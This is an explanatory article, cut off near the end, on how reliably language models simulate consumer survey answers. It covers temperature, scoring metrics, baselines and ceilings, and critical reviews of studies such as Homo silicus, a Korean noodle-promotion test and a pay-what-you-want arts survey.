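# How reliably language models measure consumer decisions: validity, clustered answers and differences between models

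## Using a language model in place of consumers

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Since about 2023, economists, marketing researchers and companies have used such models to imitate consumers. They describe a person, a product and a price to the model, ask whether that person would buy, and record the answer. A model prompted in this way is a simulated respondent, and researchers often call a collection of its answers a silicon sample or a synthetic survey. The answers arrive within minutes, cost very little and look like survey data, but it is harder to establish whether they measure what real people would decide.

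### From persona to data set

In an invented example, a company wants to know how many people would buy a steel lunch box at $24. A researcher first writes a persona, the description of a person that the model receives before the question. This persona is a 43-year-old nurse in Ohio with two children and a household income of $62,000, who takes lunch to work most days and compares prices before buying. The researcher pastes the product description and price below the persona, much as a shop would list them, and asks whether this person would buy the lunch box today, yes or no. The researcher records the model's one-word answer, swaps in the next persona, such as a retired welder in Arizona, and sends the whole text again.

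Questioning 300 personas produces 300 rows of data, each with an age, an income, a place and an answer, which researchers can analyze like an ordinary survey. If 183 of the answers are Yes, the estimated purchase share is 61 percent. A regression can relate the answers to income, and repeating the survey at two other prices, $18 and $30, gives three points on a demand curve. Repetition is easier than with people because a model has no memory of its earlier answers unless the researcher puts them in the prompt. The researcher can therefore ask the same persona about all three prices without revealing that the study is about price.

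Some personas consist of only an age and a sex, while others contain a real person's interview transcript or hundreds of that person's past survey answers. Researchers call personas of this second kind digital twins.

### Temperature

The model computes a probability for every possible next token, which may be a word or part of one. The software then draws one token according to these probabilities. For the nurse, they might be 70 percent for Yes and 30 percent for No. The software produces a longer answer, such as "$22.50", one token at a time, and each draw depends on the tokens before it.

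Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness enters the draw. At temperature T the software in effect raises each probability p to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

new probability of a word = p^(1/T) ÷ (sum of p^(1/T) over all words)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A temperature of 2 flattens the nurse's 70–30 split to about 60–40, while 0.5 sharpens it to 84–16 and 0.2 to 99–1. At 0 the formula no longer applies, and the software takes the most probable word.

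At temperature 0, asking the nurse the same question a hundred times gives a hundred Yes answers, apart from rare flips caused by hardware rounding. Nearly all the variation in the data set must then come from the personas, which may differ too little to change the answer. Suppose the probability of Yes is between 55 and 80 percent for each of the 300 personas. All 300 answer Yes, and the company records a purchase share of 100 percent, although the model's own probabilities imply a share closer to two-thirds. A higher temperature restores some variety, but this variety reflects the model's word probabilities, which need not resemble the differences between shoppers. In practice, simulated answers often still cluster on a few values.

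### What economists want to measure

Simulations usually predict whether a person buys, which brand, how many units, and the person's willingness to pay (WTP), which is the most they would pay for a product or one of its features. Demand at a given price is the share of people whose WTP is at least that price, so the spread of WTP matters as much as its average. If everyone would pay up to $22 for the lunch box, a price of $22 earns $22 per person. If half would pay up to $10 and half up to $34, the average is still $22, but a price of $22 earns $11 per person, while a price of $34 earns $17. A simulation with the right average but the wrong spread would therefore lead the company to choose the wrong price.

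Research in this field often uses pay-what-you-want (PWYW) pricing or conjoint studies. Under PWYW, buyers choose how much to pay. Because they can usually pay little or nothing, the amounts reflect generosity and a sense of fairness as well as the value of the product. A conjoint study is a survey that infers the value of product features from choices between products that differ in them. For example, people who pick a $30 lunch box with a leakproof lid over an otherwise identical $24 one without it value the lid at $6 or more.

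### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement reflects what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that shows three kilograms too much every morning is reliable, but it gives the wrong weight. If a scale instead varies by three kilograms in either direction, its owner can fix that by averaging ten readings, but averaging does not correct a scale that always reads too high.

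Simulated respondents make it easy to mistake precision for accuracy because researchers can collect so many answers with little effort. Ten thousand answers make the margin of error very small, but that margin surrounds the model's average answer, which may differ from the average among real consumers.

Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, give a real example, from health attitudes rather than shopping. They gave three models the age, sex, education, income, religion and party identification of 340 people who had answered the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and had the models predict each person's view on whether vaccines are safe. Over ten runs at temperature 0.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was almost perfectly consistent, scoring 0.970 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where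 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But it predicted that 34 percent of these people would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent had. Gemini 3 Flash was about as consistent, at 0.972, and its average answer was nearly right. Rerunning the models therefore would not have shown which one was more accurate. A low temperature also produces some of this consistency by itself, as the nurse's 99–1 split shows, so a high score is less impressive than it looks.

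Even a simulation of consumer decisions that matches the human data that researchers compare it with may not predict what people buy. Most of those data are answers to hypothetical survey questions, and people do not always buy what they say they would.

### *Homo silicus*

In economics the practice goes back largely to *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, a working paper that John Horton of MIT circulated in 2023. Horton ran the experiments in the first version on GPT-3. He has since rewritten the paper with two co-authors, and the February 2026 revision uses dozens of newer models (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2026).

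Horton and colleagues start from *Homo economicus*, the idealised person of economic theory. Economists give this person preferences and a budget, then deduce what they would do in a given situation. Horton and colleagues propose giving preferences and information to a language model, which they call *Homo silicus*, and simulating its behaviour in a scenario instead of solving equations. They offer two reasons why this might tell us something about people. Developers train models to respond to prompts much as a person would, and the training text contains a lot about economic life, from people discussing what to buy or how to bargain to the published findings of social science. They grant that including those findings also has a drawback, since a model may just repeat a result it has memorised.

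Most of the paper consists of five experiments whose human results were already known. In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 the morning after a storm, and about 82 percent called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 the question with six political personas, from socialist to libertarian, and four new prices between $16 and $100, collecting 100 answers for each combination. Left-leaning personas always condemned the rise to $20, right-leaning personas objected less, and the model generally judged larger increases more harshly. These patterns are sensible, but in about half of the combinations all 100 answers were identical, even at temperature 1, a setting that allows answers to vary.

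The second experiment uses dictator games, in which one player picks between two ways of dividing money with another. Without a persona, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek chose quite differently from the human players, even though the original study was almost certainly in their training data. When the prompt told them to care only about fairness, only about the total, or only about their own payoff, their choices matched the instruction almost perfectly. For GPT-4o, the blend of these three personas whose combined choices came closest to the human choices in six games was 53 percent self-interested, 37 percent concerned with the total and 10 percent concerned with fairness. On a new set of two-stage games, the blended samples had a mean squared error of 0.094, against 0.182 for models without personas. The error fell by about half but was still large. The square root of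 0.094 is about 0.31, so the blends typically missed the share of people choosing an option by about 31 percentage points.

The remaining experiments test whether models favour the status quo when dividing a road-safety budget, how they value lotteries and riskless bets with the same arithmetic, and how they hire under a minimum wage. The results broadly resemble human ones but differ between models. For instance, all five models in the budget experiment leaned towards whichever option the prompt presented as the status quo, but GPT-4o leaned much less than the others.

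This is indirect support for using language models in consumer research, because none of the five experiments includes a decision to buy. The snow shovel experiment comes closest, but its answers are judgments of a shop's conduct.

Horton and his two coauthors write that they "recapitulate" the old studies, avoiding the word "replicate", and that simulation results still need to be confirmed with people. They add that a persona can improve the match with human data even if people don't think the way the persona describes. They see simulation as closer to economic theory than to data collection, and as a cheap way to find ideas worth testing. They disclose that all three have a financial stake in Expected Parrot, which hosts the tools for running such simulations, and that Horton advises Anthropic.

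### Three uses that need different evidence

How good a simulated respondent has to be depends on how its answers are used. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between piloting a study, replacing the respondents, and supplementing a human sample.

Researchers can pilot a questionnaire on simulated respondents to find confusing questions or choose among several designs, then run the chosen version with people. The simulation only has to guide these choices better than the researcher's own hunches would. Horton and colleagues point out that this may not be hard, because trained social scientists are surprisingly poor at forecasting the results of experiments. If the simulation is wrong, the researcher loses some time, but the human study corrects the error.

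Choosing the sample size is the exception. The number of people a study needs rises with the variance of their answers and falls with the square of the effect it is trying to detect. If simulated answers have half the standard deviation of human ones, the calculation gives a quarter of the people required. Hullman and colleagues also describe two large comparisons in which models overestimated the size of human effects, which would lower the number further. A human study planned this way would be too small to correct errors in the simulated results.

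When a language model replaces respondents, the simulated result is the finding. The researcher therefore needs evidence that simulated and human answers agree for the quantity and population being studied, even though nobody has asked those people. Researchers usually show agreement on an older study and then apply the model to the new case. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can never rule out a systematic error in the new case, however close the earlier match. They cite a test by Cui and colleagues on 156 experiments from psychology and management. Depending on the model, simulations reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If a model produces significant results about as often when the human experiment did not as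 when it did, a significant simulated result is weak evidence of an effect in people.

The obvious remedy is to use more detailed personas, as digital twins do. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 pre-registered studies, covering 164 outcomes, in which the twins were only modestly more accurate than the underlying model. It also describes two earlier, narrower studies with promising results, in which the twins' accuracy reached 85 and 88 percent of the rate at which people reproduce their own answers when asked again.

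Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published its assessment of such twins, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really*, on September 30, 2026. In it, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that simulated samples are a poor guide to public opinion and that their errors are worst for certain groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* adds that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal. In the vaccine study by Huang and Lee, all three models also made larger errors for Republicans than for Democrats.

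Pew studied opinions, so its results do not settle how well models predict purchases. They should still worry anyone dividing a market into segments, because exaggerated group differences would make the segments look more distinct than they are. Pew does not use the method for its published polls. Deane (2026) writes in *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*, "Real people, not machines, answer our surveys." Pew accepts that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but it objects partly on principle, because it regards asking real people as the point of polling.

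A model doesn't have to be as accurate to supplement a human sample as it does to replace one. In a method called statistical calibration, some real people answer the same questions as the simulated respondents, and the researcher uses the difference between the two sets of answers to correct the larger simulated set. The method requires a suitable human sample from the population of interest. With such a sample, using a poor model wastes money but doesn't bias the estimate.

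## How agreement with human data is scored

Simulated answers can match human answers on the average, on how the average changes with price or promotion, on the full spread of answers, on each individual's answers, or on how answers depend on factors such as income. A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 empirical papers that used simulated answers. They found that 35 checked nothing more demanding than averages, 11 checked the spread, and six compared predictions with individual people's answers across several questions.

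### Averages and patterns

The simplest score compares the average human answer with the average simulated answer in each condition, such as each price, and then averages the gaps:

mean absolute error = (sum over conditions of |simulated average − human average|) ÷ number of conditions

Suppose that 80, 60 and 30 percent of real people would buy the lunch box at $18, $24 and $30, and that the simulation gives 90, 80 and 65 percent. The gaps are 10, 20 and 35 points, so the mean absolute error is about 22 points.

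To see whether the simulation gets the pattern right, meaning which conditions attract more buyers, researchers usually compute the Pearson correlation. With h for the human average in a condition and s for the simulated one, it is:

r = Σ(h − mean of h)(s − mean of s) ÷ √[Σ(h − mean of h)² × Σ(s − mean of s)²]

The correlation runs from −1 to 1. For the lunch box it is exactly 1, because every simulated share is half the human share plus 50 points. But the correlation does not measure how high the answers are or how much they change with price. A seller relying on the simulated shares would choose $30 as the best of the three prices, expecting revenue of $19.50 per person asked, when the human shares make it the worst, with revenue of $9. The correlation is also undefined when the simulated average is the same in every condition, because the formula then divides by zero.

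*LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports a similar result for real product ratings. GPT-4o and a Gemini model rated on a five-point scale how likely a described consumer was to buy each product. Their average ratings reached about 80 percent of the attainable correlation with human ratings, even though both models typically answered 3 and most people answered 4 or 5. The correlation came entirely from the models' occasional 2s and 4s. Prompts that nudged the models towards the top of the scale made the spread of their answers slightly closer to that of human answers but worsened the correlation.

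### Same average, different spread

Suppose ten people and ten simulated respondents say how many packs of coffee they would buy:

| | Packs | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 7 | 3 | 2.10 |
| Simulated | 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.45 |

The error of the average is zero, but the SD ratio (the simulated standard deviation divided by the human one) is only 0.21. Three real people buy more than half of all the coffee, while the simulation includes no such heavy buyers and no one who buys no coffee.

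Two measures compare the whole distributions. The Jensen-Shannon divergence works with the share of respondents who give each answer. If P(k) is the human share for answer k, Q(k) the simulated share and M(k) the average of the two, then:

JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂[P(k) ÷ M(k)] + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂[Q(k) ÷ M(k)]

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The coffee example scores 0.54.

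The Wasserstein distance is how far, on average, answers must move to turn one distribution into the other. With equal numbers of answers, a researcher can sort both lists, pair them off and average the gaps. For the coffee these are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the distance is 1.6 packs. For whole-number answers the general formula is:

W = Σ |H(k) − S(k)|

where H(k) and S(k) are the shares of human and simulated answers that are k or lower. This distance can never be smaller than the gap between the two averages.

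The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats answers only as labels, which suits brands. It would not change if the heaviest coffee drinker bought 12 packs instead of 7, while the Wasserstein distance would rise to 2.1. The Wasserstein distance is therefore usually better for quantities and prices. Measures of the spread can also rank models differently. In a survey of security experts, *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found high agreement by Jensen-Shannon divergence, but the models ranked quite differently on a chi-square score, and most scored far lower. The models got the general shape of the answers right but gave too much weight to rare options, which sharply lowers the chi-square score.

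### Individual people

With digital twins, researchers can check each simulated answer against the real person's own:

exact-match accuracy = number of people whose simulated answer equals their own ÷ number of people

If each simulated coffee buyer were a twin of one real person, at most three of the ten could match their person, even with the most favorable pairing. Ahn and colleagues point out that shuffling the predictions among the people would leave the average and the spread unchanged but destroy the agreement with individuals.

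For ratings and quantities, researchers often give partial credit. They divide the gap between the person's answer and the twin's answer by the range of the scale, then subtract the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the score is 0.833.

*Rethinking the Evaluation and Optimization of LLM-Based Social Simulation* (Wang, Chen and Wen, 2026) formally sets out a further weakness of exact matching. For example, a shopper might pick brand A on 60 percent of trips and brand B on 40 percent, but the researcher observes only one trip, on which the shopper picks B. A perfect simulation gives A a probability of 60 percent, so its most likely answer is A and it scores zero, while a simulation that always answers B gets a full score. Averaged over many such shoppers, the perfect simulation would score higher than one that always answers B, but only the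 same as one that always answers A, even though always answering A is wrong on 40 percent of trips.

Researchers can also compute correlation for individuals, and the method matters a great deal. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) correlated the answers of people and their digital twins one question at a time, which tests whether the twins capture differences between people. The average correlation was 0.197. Other researchers correlate across questions for one person at a time and report much higher values. A model can reach those values without any information about the person, because almost everybody agrees more with some statements than with others.

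### Regression coefficients

Many surveys exist to find out what goes with what, such as how much more people pay as their income rises. Here the researcher runs the same regression on the human and the simulated data and compares the coefficients. Some studies just count how many have the same sign. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, also use Lin's concordance coefficient, where h and s are now the human and simulated coefficients:

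concordance = 2 × covariance(h, s) ÷ [variance of h + variance of s + (mean of h − mean of s)²]

Unlike the Pearson correlation, it falls when the simulated values are too large or too small. For the lunch-box shares, it is 0.42 rather than a perfect 1.

Choi and colleagues used a South Korean survey of 1,466 people on true and false claims about COVID-19. They related each person's skill at telling the two apart to 12 characteristics, such as age and trust in intuition. A language model that had seen no human answers and judged one claim at a time produced coefficients that had a concordance of 0.71 with the human ones. The model's coefficients were on average 1.5 times as large, so a marketer relying on them would overestimate the influence of these characteristics.

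### Baselines

The simulated coffee buyers' Wasserstein distance of 1.6 packs is hard to interpret unless it is compared with predictions made without a language model. Predicting the human average of 3 packs for everyone gives a distance of 1.8, so the simulated buyers are only slightly better. Random whole numbers from 0 to 7 do far better than either, at 0.55, but that result depends on the range. Random numbers from 0 to 30 would score 12.

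A third option is the marginal baseline, which pools the human answers from all conditions and predicts that pooled distribution for each one. It captures the overall spread of answers but ignores differences between conditions. In the coffee example, which has only one condition, it would score a perfect 0 because its prediction would be the human data itself. With several conditions, its error depends only on how much the answers differ between them, so it is very hard to beat when prices or promotions barely affect people's answers.

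Baselines can change how a respectable score should be interpreted. In a study by Peng and colleagues, twins given each person's answers to more than 500 questions reached an average partial-credit accuracy of 0.748. Random answers scored 0.629, the same model with no information about the person scored 0.734, and a model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746.

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on American social attitudes. They compared the models with baselines computed from one half of the respondents and scored on the other half. A lookup table of the usual answer in each demographic group was right 58.9 percent of the time. No model beat it, though several came close, and a logistic regression reached 62.2 percent. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models' single answers were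 14 to 22 points less accurate than the table. But when prompted for the probability of each answer, the same models came within a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.023 of the overall American distributions.

### Ceilings

People also change their answers between surveys, and no simulation can match both versions, so researchers repeat the questions later to measure how consistent people are. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,058 Americans and 17 tasks, including a set of purchase decisions about 40 products. People reproduced their own answers with 81.72 percent accuracy, and their simulated twins, built on GPT-4.1-mini, reached 71.72 percent. The twins' accuracy divided by the people's gives the 88 percent mentioned earlier. But random guessing scored 59.17 percent, so the twins covered only 56 percent of the distance between guessing and people's own accuracy.

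Ahn and colleagues rescored these twins and added a baseline that predicts the average answer of the other participants. The baseline was more accurate, reaching 92.6 percent of the ceiling compared with 89.0 percent for the twins. The researchers then subtracted the average answer to each question, leaving only the differences between people. When people answered again, 61.2 percent of the variance in these differences persisted. The twins' predictions accounted for 5.3 percent of the variance, about a tenth of what was attainable.

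Newer models with richer personas can do better on opinions. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), since revised, now uses Claude Opus 5.5. Given a two-hour interview and a person's other survey answers, the model matched 72.8 percent of that person's answers to the General Social Survey. Always choosing the most common answer matched 59.3 percent, and people matched their own earlier answers 79.5 percent of the time, so the model closed two-thirds of the gap between those two figures. In five economic games with real money, the same method had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, no better than predicting the sample average for everyone (0.28). People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. The games are more relevant to consumer research because they involve choices about money.

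Average answers are much more repeatable than individual answers. In the data of Toubia and colleagues, the average demand curves from the two rounds of purchase questions were practically identical, so shoppers' inconsistency is a poor explanation for errors in a simulated demand curve.

Small human samples also limit the attainable score. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) accounts for this by scoring one group of human respondents against another, which shows how much error even a perfect simulation would have. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) splits its respondents in a similar way and finds that a model that predicted every society's true average would still correlate only 0.90 with the survey. Researchers who cannot repeat their survey sometimes take a ceiling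 from earlier work. For example, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) uses a pooled figure of 0.78 for how consistently people answer the same questions twice.

### Ten models buy instant noodles

*Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these scores on a consumer decision. The researchers scored ten models against an experiment their group ran in Korea in 2010. Nobody had released the data, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The 52 respondents, all in their twenties, imagined shopping for a week's groceries and saw three brands of instant noodles: Shin, Samyang and Jin. In each of 12 scenarios, one brand came with a promotion: a coupon for about 35 percent off, three packs for the price of two, a free gift or a prize draw. Respondents said whether they would buy, which brand and how many packs.

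The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, four Qwen models and two built on Llama. Each prompt contained a real respondent's profile and one scenario, and each model answered it five times, for a total of 3,120 answers per model for every version of the prompt. Moon and colleagues varied whether the prompt contained pictures, whether the profile was prose or a structured list, and whether the model wrote out reasoning before answering.

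No model matched human decisions about whether to buy more closely than the marginal baseline, which had a mean absolute error of 1.3 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an error of 2.3 points. Four models bought in every scenario, so their correlation with the human pattern is undefined. The marginal baseline never varies either, but Moon and colleagues record its correlation as 0. Three other models had negative correlations, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro had a significantly positive one (0.587).

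We can learn little about the models from these results because the human purchase rate barely varied across promotions. The four models that always bought missed that rate by 4.8 points, so people bought about 95 percent of the time. The rate for a promotion typically differed from the average by 1.3 points, less than the 1.9 points that one of the 52 respondents accounts for, so there was hardly any pattern for the models' answers to match. Gemini's correlation was only just significant, and with six models tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

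The models matched human data much better on brand choice. The largest Qwen model reached a correlation of 0.957 with the human pattern and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.014, well below the marginal baseline's 0.074. Four other models also beat the baseline on divergence. But the prompts included each person's brand preferences, for example 50 percent Shin, 30 percent Samyang and 20 percent Jin, along with the brand on promotion. A model could score well by repeating these numbers and leaning towards the promoted brand. A fairer baseline would do the same without a language model, but Moon and colleagues do not include one. The result is decent evidence that models can adjust known preferences for a promotion, but weak evidence that they can predict preferences that aren't in the prompt.

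The main finding concerns quantity:

| Prediction | Error of the average (packs) | Correlation across promotions | Wasserstein distance (packs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.425 | 0.768 | 1.467 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 2.098 | 0.121 | 1.669 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.726 | 0.540 | 1.810 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.901 | 0.477 | 1.968 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 2.631 | −0.405 | 2.977 |
| Marginal baseline | 0.582 | 0 | 0.641 |
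| Everyone at the human average | 0 | 1 | 2.665 |
| Uniform baseline | 4.481 | 0 | 4.623 |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from the human distributions as the marginal baseline was. Moon and colleagues conclude that the models respond somewhat to promotions but don't reproduce the variety among shoppers, and that judging the models by averages can be misleading. This test also gave the models helpful information, because the personas included how many packs the person bought in a normal week.

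The baseline has an advantage, however, because Moon and colleagues computed it from the same answers they scored it on, where Chen and colleagues would have used other people's answers. The promotions also moved the average quantity by only about 0.6 packs, while individual shoppers typically differed from the average by 2.7, and Moon and colleagues acknowledge that such small effects favor the baseline. They report no human ceiling, but a rough one can be calculated. If quantities followed a bell curve with that spread, a simulation that reproduced the whole population perfectly would still miss a sample of 52 people by about 0.6 packs. No model could have beaten the baseline's 0.641 by much, so losing to it counts less against the models than it might seem to. A distance of 1.467 is still far worse than a good simulation should manage.

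The marginal baseline also had a smaller error on the average quantity than any model. A researcher who looked only at averages would still have seen a sign of the problem by comparing the models with this baseline.

Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. Two models, including Llama 3.2 11B, have a Wasserstein distance below their error on the average, which is impossible if both scores come from the same answers combined in the same way. Moon and colleagues also write that every model falls between the marginal baseline and the baseline that puts everyone at the average, but GPT-4.1-nano and one other model do worse than both. The large gap between the models and the marginal baseline holds despite these problems, but small differences between models are not very reliable.

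### Reasoning made the match worse

In the reasoning versions of the prompt, the model first wrote background assumptions about the shopper and about Korean supermarkets in 2010, which were then included in the prompt for all 12 scenarios. The average correlation with human answers fell from 0.759 without this text to 0.722 when the model wrote freely and 0.692 when the prompt specified what to cover. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence rose from 0.264 to 0.286 and 0.290, respectively. Moon and colleagues suggest that written reasoning commits a model to one story about the shopper and so makes its answers less varied.

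That explanation is plausible, but Moon and colleagues did not test it directly, and the effect is modest. They call it the largest of the three prompt effects, but the persona's format had a larger effect in their figures, with an average correlation of 0.800 for a structured list and 0.720 for prose. They describe these averages as covering all models and all three decisions, yet the correlations they list for each model average only about 0.4, so it is unclear what the averages include. The finding is a good reason to test a prompt without reasoning, but it does not establish that reasoning generally reduces simulated consumers' agreement with human data.

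### The best model depends on the score

The ranking of models depends on the measure. Qwen3-VL 8B has the lowest error on the average quantity of noodles but comes fourth on Wasserstein distance. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first on Wasserstein distance but seventh on brand choice, where the largest Qwen model comes first. The order of the baselines changes too. The baseline that assigns everyone the human average scores perfectly in the first two columns of the table, but eight of the ten models beat it in the third.

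The model that is most accurate about individuals can have the worst overall distribution. When Chen and colleagues had each model give a single answer per person on American attitudes, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most accurate about individuals (58.7 percent) but had the worst distribution (a divergence of 0.090). Llama 8B was the least accurate about individuals (49.6 percent) but had the best distribution (0.056). Choi and colleagues found a milder conflict between measures. Of the six methods they compared, showing the model five people's answers and asking about all the claims at once gave the second-best distribution but the worst match to the human correlations between characteristics and skill.

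The right score for a company depends on the decision it is making. Forecasting total sales requires an accurate average, and setting a price requires an accurate spread of willingness to pay. Tailoring offers to particular customers requires accuracy about individuals, where the evidence for simulated respondents is weakest.

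## A pay-what-you-want experiment repeated with GPT-4o, LLaMA and Qwen

Almost everyone in the noodle experiment bought something, so it could hardly test whether a model knows who will refuse. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Pay What LLM Wants*, provide a harder test. They had three models predict whether 522 Koreans would attend a museum exhibition and a piano recital, and how much each would pay. About a fifth of the real people refused the exhibition even at a price of their own choosing, and more than a third refused the recital. (The paper is separate from the one on COVID-19 claims by Choi, Kim and colleagues.)

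### The survey and the simulation

The human answers come from an earlier survey of 254 men and 268 women aged 30 to 39. Their answers to 65 questions about themselves were later used to create the personas. The questions cover income and spending, education, recent visits to concerts and museums, attitudes to the arts, and whether the person feels guilty about paying less than a fair amount. The survey also included a short quiz, with questions such as who painted the Mona Lisa.

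Participants then imagined having three or four free hours near the National Museum of Korea in Seoul, which was showing portraits from Britain's National Portrait Gallery for 9,000 won (about $8). They said whether they would go at that price, whether they would go if they could choose what to pay, and, if so, how much they would pay. Anyone who turned down the pay-what-you-want offer gave reasons. Participants next answered the same questions about a recital by the pianist Son Yeol-eum at the Seoul Arts Center, with seats at 30,000 won (about $26).

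The human participants did not actually pay the prices they named, so they could give idealistic answers without any real constraint. Choi and colleagues criticize simulations of attitude surveys for the same reason. Participants also saw the regular price before naming their own, which probably pulled their answers towards it.

Choi and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, both from 2024, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from early 2025. All three models can read images, so the researchers gave them the posters and photographs as well as the text, all in the original Korean. They set the temperature to 0.

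The researchers ran the survey under two conditions. In the sequential condition, the model's own answers stay in the conversation and it builds on them. In the human-guided condition, the researchers replace each answer with the real person's before asking the next question. Suppose a participant refused the exhibition at 9,000 won but would have gone for less, and the model wrongly predicts that she would pay the full price. In the sequential condition, the model continues as if she had accepted. In the human-guided condition, it receives her real refusal, and it has both of her real decisions by the time it names a price. This makes the task easier, but a company that uses simulated respondents because it has no human answers can't do the same.

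### A mix-up between the exhibition and the concert

Choi and colleagues seem to have swapped the art exhibition and the concert somewhere in the paper. According to the appendix, 409 people would attend the exhibition and 327 would attend the concert. But in the main results, the human-guided price scores for music are 15.65, 26.41 and 33.74 percent, which are 64, 108 and 138 people out of 409, and the scores for art are whole numbers of people out of 327.

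The appendix is probably right. The prices in its art regressions center on about 5,000 won, which is sensible for a 9,000-won exhibition but very low for a 30,000-won recital. Each model should also have scored about the same in both conditions on the first exhibition question, because there were no earlier answers to replace. LLaMA's score on the first question changed by 3 points for the event marked as music and by 18 points for the one marked as art, so the results marked as music most likely belong to the exhibition.

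### The best score came from saying yes to almost everyone

In the sequential condition, LLaMA predicted that 521 of the 522 people would go to the exhibition if they could choose the price. It was right for 78.54 percent of them, the best score of the three models. As 409 people had said yes, and the one person LLaMA marked as a no had indeed refused, the score is:

(409 + 1) ÷ 522 = 78.54 percent

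Predicting yes for everyone, without a model or personas, is correct for 409 of 522 people, or 78.35 percent. LLaMA's predictions with 65-item personas were therefore correct for one more person. Its concert score of 62.84 percent fits the same pattern, since it equals (327 + 1) ÷ 522.

The published figures also show how well each model separated the people who would go from those who would not. The number of correct yeses follows from the totals:

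correct yeses = (correct answers + human yeses + model yeses − 522) ÷ 2

GPT-4o predicted correctly for 299 people and predicted 254 yeses, so this calculation gives 220. The three middle columns of the table below use the same calculation or the counts used in it. All percentages are for the sequential condition.

| | Predicted yeses, exhibition | Yes for the 409 who would go | Yes for the 113 who would not | Accuracy, exhibition | Accuracy, concert |
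|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 254 | 54% | 30% | 57.28% | 67.82% |
| LLaMA | 521 | 100% | 99% | 78.54% | 62.84% |
| Qwen | 453 | 89% | 77% | 75.10% | 64.75% |
| Yes for everyone | 522 | 100% | 100% | 78.35% | 62.64% |

For the exhibition, GPT-4o had the worst accuracy but was the best at distinguishing people who would go from those who would not. It predicted yes for 54 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, a gap of 24 points, compared with about 12 for Qwen and 1 for LLaMA. Its accuracy was low because it greatly underestimated attendance, predicting 49 percent when the human figure was 78 percent. Qwen came closest, at 87 percent. Refusals were more common for the concert, so predicting yes for everyone was less accurate there, and GPT-4o had the best accuracy.

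The table lists Qwen's 453 yes answers under the exhibition, which is an assumption because the appendix prints the same count for both events. The appendix also repeats GPT-4o's count for both events, but that count fits only the exhibition, because the formula would give 206.5 people for the concert, which is not a whole number.

Newer models can fail in the same way, as four did in the noodle study.

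In the human-guided condition, the models saw each person's real answer about the regular price. LLaMA reached 80.84 percent on the exhibition, but GPT-4o (70.50 percent) and Qwen (76.82 percent) still did worse than predicting yes for everyone. All three beat that baseline on the concert, with GPT-4o reaching 76.44 percent. However, the first answer partly determines the second, because someone willing to pay 30,000 won should also be willing to come at a price of their own choosing.

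### Fewer than one person in twenty predicted in full

Choi and colleagues also counted the participants for whom a model got every answer right. In the sequential condition, GPT-4o's answers were all correct for 24 participants (4.60 percent), and LLaMA's and Qwen's for four each. With the real answers inserted, the figures were 4.02 percent for GPT-4o, 0.96 percent for LLaMA and 4.41 percent for Qwen.

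The test behind these poor results is very strict because the predicted price must match to the won. If a person would pay 7,000 won, predictions of 6,000 and 60,000 count as equally wrong. A partial-credit score or an average error in won would be a much better measure of whether the predictions are useful, but Choi and colleagues report neither. It is fair to conclude that the models could not reproduce individual people's answers, but not that their prices were usually far off.

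### Qwen's prices became more accurate as they bunched together

Human prices varied widely, while the models' prices clustered on a few amounts. Qwen was a partial exception in the sequential condition. It refused to name a price for 69 people, but the prices it did name were spread somewhat like human prices and varied sensibly with the persona. They were about 30 percent higher for each additional point the persona scored on a five-point scale of attitudes to the arts.

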